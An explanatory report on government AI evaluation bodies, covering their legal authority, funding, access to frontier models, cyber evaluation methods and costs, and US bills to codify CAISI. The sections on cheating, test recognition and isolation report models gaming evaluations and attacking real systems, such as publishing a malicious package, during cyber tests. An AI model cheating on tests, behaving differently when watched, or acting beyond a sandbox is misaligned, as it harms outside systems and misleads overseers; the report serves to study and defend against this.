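# Government AI standards and evaluation bodies: legal authority, budgets, staff and access to frontier models

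## What these bodies do, and how authority, money, staff and access differ

Government AI evaluation bodies test frontier models, develop ways of measuring them, or do both. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies build nearly all of them. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

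These bodies mainly test AI models. Staff give a model tasks related to a particular danger, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes such evaluations as central to the earliest institutes and groups the surrounding work into research, standards and cooperation. Much of the research is on the tests themselves. Standards work means writing procedures that companies and other testers can follow, and cooperation covers dealings with companies, other governments and the body's own ministers. The AI Security Institute's listed tasks include testing models before release, informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and funding outside research. CAISI's list is similar but also includes looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems and serving as industry's main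 point of contact in the US government for testing.

A regulator applies rules that bind companies and can punish those that break them. A standards body can publish a method for testing whether a model helps with cyber attacks, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. Araujo and colleagues found no regulatory powers in the British, American or Japanese institutes, while the EU AI Office both regulates and does much of what an institute does. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice, because a regulator can adopt a standard that began as advice.

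### Where the institutes came from

The model for these bodies is British. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 around the Bletchley summit, the first of a series of international meetings on AI safety. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The EU had begun designing an institution in 2021 and launched the AI Office in early 2024. Singapore repurposed an existing research centre, and Canada and France made plans. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or plans for one.

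The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The American one became CAISI in June 2025. In its press statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce presented that change as a turn away from regulation and towards innovation. Reports from November 2026 call the American body CAISSI.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on evidence up to August 2026. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying companies' claims. The assessment relies on public information, so it may undercount countries that test models without announcing it.

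An institute needs legal authority, money, staff and access to models, and it gets them from different places. Legal authority, meaning what the institute may or must do and whether anyone has to obey it, comes from a legislature or a minister. Money comes through a budget. The institute competes with AI companies to hire staff, especially people who can design and run difficult tests. Access to models and to the people who built them usually comes from the developer. Computing power can be a matter of money or access, since an institute can buy it or a government can grant time on a national supercomputer.

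The early institutes differed widely in funding, staff and legal authority. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported that the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and the EU AI Office had €46.5 million and a law to enforce. The sums are not directly comparable, because the UK figure runs to 2030, the US figure covers 2024/25 and the EU figure is set-up funding. Still, the UK institute, the best funded of the three, had no power over companies.

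### Authority by decision and authority by statute

Statutory authority is a power or duty that a legislature gives a body by law. A body can exist without any of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the US institute and set out its new tasks in a single announcement, and a later secretary can undo those changes just as quickly.

HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) restates the general rule that British ministers may do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit. A minister can therefore set up a research team inside a department without a new Act, provided that the department already has legal cover for the spending. However, most significant new policies that ministers intend to last need their own legislation before the department spends money on delivering them, with exceptions for initiatives of no more than two years or £2.75 million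 a year. A department must also have the necessary legal powers before it founds a separate public body.

The American default is the opposite. An agency may perform only those functions for which Congress has given it authority in some form, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide. A centre that a cabinet secretary creates must therefore rely on the authority that the law gives its parent agency.

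A statute of its own makes a body more permanent, because a minister cannot abolish by announcement alone what a legislature has created by law. A statute can also fix duties that outlast a shortage of money. Saturno notes that if Congress fails to fund a duty, the duty normally still exists and the agency simply lacks the means to carry it out. This protects the body formally but can leave it with obligations it cannot meet. Some statutes also let the body demand documents or access to a model and penalise a company that refuses. The EU AI Office has powers of this sort under the AI Act. A statute that made a voluntary testing centre permanent without granting such powers would leave companies as free to decline testing as they were before.

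### Money: permission, cash and stopgaps

In US law, an authorisation of appropriations permits or recommends funding up to a stated level but provides no money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend a stated sum.

If Congress authorises a sum for a testing programme but appropriates only half of it, the programme can spend only that half. If Congress appropriates money without passing an authorisation of appropriations, the agency can usually still spend it. This is because a law that assigns functions to an agency is itself sufficient authority for Congress to fund them, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. House rules let a member object to an unauthorised appropriation during debate, but the objection has no effect once the appropriation becomes law. GAO calls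 an authorisation act "basically a directive to Congress itself", and Congress may follow it, exceed it or fall short of it.

The wording of an appropriation determines whether an amount is a ceiling or a floor. If Congress gives an agency $100, of which "up to" $10 is for a testing centre, the agency may spend anything from nothing to $10 on the centre and use the rest for its other work. If the law provides "no less than" $10, the agency must keep $10 for the centre and cannot move any unspent part of it to other work. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) identifies "not to exceed" and "not less than" as the firmest phrases for setting a maximum and a minimum. In 2002 GAO applied the rule to a clause that gave the UN Population Fund "not more than" $34 million of a larger sum, and concluded that the law did not require the State Department to give the fund anything.

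An authorisation can also set a floor. This does not oblige Congress to appropriate the money, but GAO holds that if Congress later appropriates a lump sum without mentioning the floor, the agency must respect it. On that reasoning, the US immigration service had to set aside $2 million of its 1979 funds for cases against alleged Nazi war criminals.

Some budget figures appear only in the congressional committee reports that accompany a bill, and these do not bind an agency unless the law itself adopts them. GAO gives the example of Project Sanguine, a Navy system for signalling to submarines. House and Senate negotiators settled on $8.3 million for fiscal year 1974, but the Act itself contained only a $2.6 billion lump sum for research and development. The Navy spent more than $11 million on the project, and GAO found no violation. Most agencies still comply with such figures because a committee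 they disregard may hold it against them at the next budget hearing. Neither the executive branch nor the courts treat GAO's opinions as controlling.

If Congress has not finished its appropriations when the fiscal year begins on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at about last year's rate. For example, a programme that received $10 million last year would get $2 million under a resolution lasting 73 days, a fifth of the year. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) reports that Congress enacted such laws for all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977. Between fiscal years 1998 and 2025, agencies spent an average of 118 days a year under them before Congress completed that year's appropriations, and for 2025 a continuing resolution covered the whole year. These laws typically bar agencies from using the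 money to start activities that had no funding the year before, although Congress can write in exceptions. An established AI evaluation programme therefore stays at about the same size while the models it tests improve, and a new one may have to wait to start.

In Britain, the Treasury agrees multi-year budgets with departments at spending reviews, and Parliament then votes limits for each department every year. According to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), spending authority that a department has not used by 31 March lapses, but the department can move money between activities within a voted limit, subject to Treasury rules. A unit inside a ministry therefore depends more on its own department and the Treasury than on a budget line that Parliament has voted for it. The EU plans further ahead, with a seven-year framework that caps spending by broad category. Within that framework,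 the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, agree a budget each year. The AI Office is part of the Commission and depends on what the Commission allots to it.

### Depth of access

Pre-deployment access means being able to test a model before its developer releases it. Depth of access is separate and refers to how much of the model the tester can reach. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides depth of access into ordered levels.

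At the lowest level of access, the tester has no access before release and uses the public product like any customer, so its findings come too late to affect the release. This testing shows how the product behaves with its safeguards on, but not what the model could do without them. Limits on the number of queries may also prevent the tester from doing enough runs for a reliable statistic.

Black-box access lets the tester put questions to the unreleased model and read its answers. How much this reveals depends on which version the developer supplies. A model that declines to explain a cyber attack may be unable to, or may only have learned to refuse. The tester can tell these apart by using a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or by reading the model's written reasoning. The tester can also estimate how much protection the safety filters give by testing the model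 with them on and off. But testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill in choosing them.

Grey-box access lets a tester see part of how a model works, such as its log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, further training on examples that the tester picks. If a little fine-tuning brings out a harmful skill, safety training had probably hidden the skill without removing it.

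White-box access, the highest level, lets testers see the model's internal states and the signals that developers use to train it. Testers can look for signs of deception, alter the internal states directly, and find hidden behaviour that they would miss by only questioning the model. This level is also the riskiest for the developer, because a tester could reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can reduce this risk by letting testers work on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers. They say less about staffing, though a body gains little from white-box access unless it employs people who know how to use it.

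The labels for types of access are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with training data and company documents. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, grey-box access means access to the logs and settings of a deployed system, but not to the model's internals. An announcement that a government has "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the testers can do.

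Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from the access ladder, and a shortage of either can limit an evaluation even when access is otherwise generous. A tester who knows what went into the training data, or what the company's own tests found, has a better idea of where to look. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In most cases the developer still decides how much information, time and access testers get, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it often gives outsiders only black-box access.

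## What one evaluation of a frontier model requires

A tester needs more than access to a model before an evaluation can start. UK AISI has published the task counts, computing budgets and success rates of several cyber evaluations, which show what else is required.

### The question and the tasks

An institute first has to decide which danger it is testing for and frame a question more specific than "Can this model hack?" UK AISI, for example, has tested whether a model with a foothold in a small company's network could take over the rest without human help. Choosing such questions requires people who know how real attacks happen and where attackers get stuck, but no computing power. Some of that knowledge is secret, and AISI argued in October 2024 that state testers are unusually well placed to use it.

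Security specialists then turn the question into tasks. The simpler kind is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. Software can score the attempt, since the flag is either right or wrong. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported 96 such tasks in the institute's suite. It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time: 18 that need a technical background but little security experience, 25 that need roughly one to three years in security, 19 that need three to ten years and eight that need ten years or more.

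The harder kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from end to end. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Experts have to build a range, and it needs servers to run on.

An institute can save effort by borrowing public tasks, but their solutions may be online or in a model's training data. For a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The two institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, seven days after Moonshot released K3. A week is hardly enough to build a realistic network, so an institute has to do most of this work before the model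 arrives.

### The model, the software and the repeats

The developer usually runs the model on its own chips and lets the tester send requests to it, so an institute can test a closed model without owning specialised hardware. But the tester needs the right version of the model. For the K3 comparison, CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off. K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selective set of tests.

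Two versions of the same model can score differently. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the Anthropic model, tested in April 2026, solved one cyber range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts and could not finish another, Cooling Tower. A newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

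A language model only produces text, so engineers have to build software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and repeats the cycle. UK AISI has its own open-source framework for this, Inspect. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and can process only a limited number at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the software replace the older part of the session's record with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without that step, a model could run out of room in the middle of a long attack, and the tester would record a failure that is weak evidence about the model's hacking ability.

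Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, takes researchers who know how the model tends to behave. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple. They gave the model a large token budget and the summaries, and let it submit more than one answer. They describe the results as a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve. In the cyber tests, the model also received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. This is less of an unfair advantage than it would be in a mathematics exam, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

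A model's results vary between attempts, so testers repeat each task. UK AISI typically makes five attempts at a capture-the-flag task and ten at a cyber range. Such small samples give imprecise estimates. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Averages over dozens of tasks are steadier, but an institute still needs a statistician to judge which differences are real. UK AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing power elsewhere.

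### Computing budget and measured capability

Until late 2025, allowing a model more tokens or turns rarely changed the result of a cyber test, because models got stuck early. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. UK AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking ability, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and about 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

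The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens.

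McFadyen and colleagues analysed a larger set of results, covering 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached that limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stalled at a low level, and Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the top. With 50 million tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

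UK AISI also measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the two-hour one, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it that May. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

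A test with a low token limit understates a model's ability because longer tasks take more tokens. The limit stops the hardest tasks first, while easy ones still get a full attempt. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for the version of Mythos Preview that finishes the range in six attempts out of ten. A minister could reasonably conclude from that score that the danger did not yet exist.

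More computing helps much more on some tasks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues went well beyond the usual computing budgets, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on research mathematics and on a broad exam of expert knowledge. On a medical benchmark, scores rose by only 0.3 points, even though the limit went from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can when code either runs or fails.

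Tests with low token limits are still useful for comparing models, because they can rank models correctly even when they score all of them too low. UK AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track models over time. In its study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, it matched them to the same closed models at 2.5 million and at 50 million tokens.

### Human comparisons and transcripts

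A success rate is more useful to a policymaker when it comes with a human comparison, which requires experienced security professionals to take the same tests while being timed. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed people on over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had attempted those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small token limit, so the suite could no longer measure the upper limit of that model's ability.

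The test environment can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. Finishing it is evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but much weaker evidence that it could attack a well-defended network such as a bank's.

Someone also has to check how the model got its answer. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the testing software. Attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. When the testers asked about it afterwards, in less than half of cases the models described what they had done as wrong.

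UK AISI checks for cheating with an automated monitor and staff who read transcripts. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results. Reading transcripts takes time, which delays publication. The review was also limited for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because the institute could not see their full written reasoning.

### Isolation

In a cyber evaluation, evaluators give a model hacking tools and a difficult target, usually with its safeguards off. If the model can reach the internet from the test environment, it may attack other people's computers.

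Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents from 2026, involving four models and seven runs, in tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, long enough for much to happen unobserved. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

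UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own in August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst, a model tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The activity began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. General security monitoring raised the alert, because the institute had no system monitoring the evaluation itself. The institute's investigation found no resulting harm.

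A testing facility therefore needs limits on which outside addresses a model can reach and a live monitor that can stop a run, as well as physical separation from other systems. Someone must also check that each task can be solved within the rules. In some of the UK runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete without leaving the exercise. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards forbidden methods. It has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

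Even good isolation can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A government body with weak security could therefore lose access to such models, as well as cause an accident.

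### When a model recognises a test

Testers want to know how a model will behave in use, but a test can't show this if the model recognizes that it is being tested and acts differently. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which would make its score too low. It might also follow rules during a test of conduct that it would break in real work, which would make it look safer than it is.

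Test environments contain many clues about who is running them. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. The trial examined what an agent can learn and did not establish that the agent would have behaved differently as a result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) states that recent models do adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and that full access to a model's weights does not solve the problem. The paper is a work of political theory and takes the finding from other research.

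In the Anthropic incidents, models treated the real internet as a simulation. In July the company suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought it had trusted the models' own statements too much. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make the setting look more real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence that the setting was real was unambiguous.

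Anthropic then simulated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about how far it applies outside a simulation.

Testers can make an exercise more realistic, or compare a model's written reasoning and internal states with its actions. Realism conflicts with isolation, because a sealed network is a clue that the work is not real. Comparing reasoning and internal states with actions requires deeper kinds of access, which developers rarely grant. Until these methods improve, a clean result in a test of conduct is weaker evidence than a successful attack in a test of ability, because the attack shows that the model can carry it out.

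### Reporting

The final step is to decide what to publish. Technical and security staff have to remove details that would help an attacker or expose a developer's secrets. This can be quick. For example, UK AISI released its Mythos Preview findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies.

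McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a model's success rate as a curve across computing budgets, along with the rules of the test. A percentage alone doesn't show whether a model failed because it was weak or because it ran out of tokens.

### What one test costs

The cost of running the model is tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token. The example below uses UK AISI's 96 tasks and five attempts per task, with a budget of first 5 million and then 50 million tokens per attempt. It assumes that every attempt uses its full budget.

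Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists token prices of $8 per million for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for input that the system has already stored. An agent rereads its record at every step, so most of its tokens are stored input. Assuming a mix of 95% stored input, 4% new input and 1% output, the average price is $0.91 per million tokens. A 100-million-token run would therefore cost $91, close to the $85 that UK AISI reported for a run of that size on two earlier Claude models.

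Staff time in this example costs about $1,150 a day. That figure is the top ordinary salary at UK AISI, which The New York Times gives as £145,000 (about $195,000), plus an assumed 30% for overheads, divided by an assumed 220 working days.

| Item | Basic test | Ten times the budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 480 | 480 | AISI's task and attempt counts |
| Tokens per attempt | 5 million | 50 million | Assumed; the higher figure matches AISI's limit |
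| Total tokens | 2.4 billion | 24 billion | Calculated |
| Model cost at $0.91 per million | $2,184 | $21,840 | List prices, assumed mix |
| Staff time | 120 person-days | 150 person-days | Assumed: six people for four weeks, then 30 extra days for longer transcripts |
| Staff cost | $138,000 | $172,500 | Calculated |
| Total | about $140,000 | about $194,000 | Calculated |

Increasing the computing budget tenfold raises the total cost by only about 39%, because people cost far more than tokens. The actual model bill would probably be even lower. UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so 480 of them would cost about $4,800. But without the discount for stored input, the larger test would cost about $200,000 in tokens alone. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, the same mix of tokens would cost about $44,000.

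The table also leaves out the cost of building the tasks. If each took an assumed five person-days to build and check, the suite would cost about $550,000 before the first evaluation, although the institute could reuse it many times.

Falling token prices help less than they seem to, because models can complete longer tasks each year and longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. It also found that the number of tokens a task needs is proportional to the human time it takes, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Together these figures imply that the longest feasible tasks need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. The price per token would have to fall by 71% to 83% a year to keep the cost of one attempt level. By comparison, Anthropic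 cut its price by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

Prices fall much faster for abilities that are no longer new. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released less than seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, got as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, at an estimated $46 per run compared with $85. An evaluation body gains little from this, since its job is to test the newest models. Cheaper tokens also let attackers afford longer attempts, so a realistic test has to allow for them.

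Some attempts are already far longer than those in the example. UK AISI cites a test of rebuilding software in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At $0.91 per million tokens, a 1-billion-token attempt costs $910, and 480 of them cost about $437,000. Comparing models with humans on tasks of that length would be a heavier burden, because each comparison would take weeks of a specialist's time.

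## The US centre: its legal basis and the bills to put it into statute

CAISI does its testing under the powers that Congress gave NIST for measurement and standards. Congress has passed no law that creates the centre, sets its duties or gives it power over AI companies.

### The powers it borrows from NIST

NIST's general charter, 15 U.S.C. 272, authorises the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to take all actions "necessary and appropriate" for the institute's purposes. Those purposes include developing methods of measurement, helping industry improve its technology, and working with other agencies on standards. The charter also lets NIST sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. Under such an agreement, a government laboratory can study a company's product on terms both sides accept.

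Another section, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, which Congress added through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, deals with AI directly. It makes NIST responsible for advancing AI guidelines, methods and voluntary standards, and lets it support research on measuring the safety and robustness of AI systems, including how well they withstand hostile inputs. Testing whether a model can break into a network fits within that mandate, although Congress was thinking more of published technical standards than of confidential tests on unreleased products.

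Neither section mentions CAISI. NIST has a legal mandate to work on AI measurement, and successive secretaries have chosen to run part of that work through a unit with its own name and director.

The U.S. Secretary of Commerce can set much of CAISI's remit alone, as the department's June 2025 statement shows. In it, the department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. It also told the centre to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

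A later secretary could just as easily widen the range of risks, drop the diplomatic task, let the agreements with companies lapse, or move the staff into one of NIST's laboratories and close the centre. Congress's 2026 appropriation would do little to prevent this, because it gave the centre "up to" $10 million and set no minimum. The secretary could not cancel NIST's own duties under 278h-1, but NIST could carry them out without a separate centre.

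By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, a change that also needed no legislation.

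### What the centre cannot do

CAISI cannot make a company submit a model for testing or hand over documents such as training records and internal test results. It also cannot delay or stop a release. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the centre can test only what is publicly available, including any weights the developer has published. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre's findings.

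The centre's parent department does have some coercive power. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls this a de facto licensing regime. Bullock argues that the government improvised it from powers Congress had not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

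According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, but its results seem to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government could therefore stop a model on security grounds without giving CAISI, the office with the technical evidence, a formal part in the decision.

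### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363 in the U.S. House of Representatives, has gone furthest of the bills that would put the centre into statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. The 16 June draft would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre in NIST within 60 days of enactment and appoint a director within three months. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

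The director would have to:

- evaluate and improve defences against attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, tampering with it or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards;
- set up a process for voluntary agreements under which companies and the centre test frontier systems for risks to national or economic security;
- evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", and look for foreign interference in AI systems;
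- support NIST's laboratories in writing voluntary standards, and assess whether developers adopt them;
- compare American AI capabilities with those of rival countries.

This goes beyond the 2025 announcement. The agreements would cover classified as well as unclassified evaluations. The director would have 180 days to publish a definition of the frontier systems the law covers. The Executive Office of the President would have to include the director in any AI policy process it convenes, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

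The bill repeatedly rules out compulsion, giving the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority and leaving existing reporting requirements unchanged. The director must evaluate American frontier systems but has no right to see one before release. If a company declined an agreement, the centre could meet its duty only by testing the released product.

The draft would strongly protect the information that companies share. The centre could not publish a developer's information without consent, and the information would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Federal, state, local and tribal governments could not use it to regulate the company's related activities. This restriction might affect a case like Fable 5. If CAISI found a dangerous ability while testing a model under a voluntary agreement, a company could argue that Commerce may not base an export-control order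 on the finding. The draft does not settle whether an export licence counts as regulation, or whether the centre's test results count as information that the company provided.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The section would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year of authorised funding.

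The bill also lets the Secretary hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the rate set for the vice president. The Secretary could still hire as many employees on ordinary government pay as the budget allowed, but AI companies pay the most skilled testers far above government scales.

### The committee vote and what happened next

The House Science, Space and Technology Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee put off the disputes over money and staff. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to authorise $100 million a year, but withdrew it. He said that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed and that the figure would be clearer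 when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher sum but did not want the authorisation to endanger the bill's progress.

Accounts of the funding amendment differ. The House Science Committee's record lists a withdrawn amendment on appropriations and loan repayment under Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and only the amendment on experts under Obernolte. Transformer's sources said a procedural rule stopped the larger sum before anyone formally introduced it. According to Transformer, the rule bars a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. In all three accounts, the Science Committee did not adopt a higher figure. If Transformer is right about the ceiling, the $20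 million reflects a procedural limit more than an estimate of what the work costs.

The bill has not become law. FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker from a science-policy news service, lists the committee's approval as the latest action, so in early December the bill was still waiting for a vote of the full House. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. It could still pass as part of a larger bill, as the 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend did when it was included in an annual defence authorisation act.

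### The other proposals

Two other bills would also put a voluntary centre into statute. Senator Todd Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, S. 3952, on 26 February, and congress.wiki, a private legislative database, shows no progress since then. It would create a centre at NIST, a consortium of outside organisations and a programme of shared facilities for testing AI. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in April, has a section on CAISI with a similar purpose but looser wording. It lists activities the centre "may" carry out and makes setting it up subject to the availability of appropriations. NIST's director or a designee would lead the centre.

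Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a much stronger body in a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft reuses text from Young's bill to codify CAISI. It would also move the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors for AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office says each of these companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, give it sufficient access to company materials, and report serious safety incidents to CAISI. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk. Violations of the transparency and reporting rules could bring fines of up to $1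 million a day.

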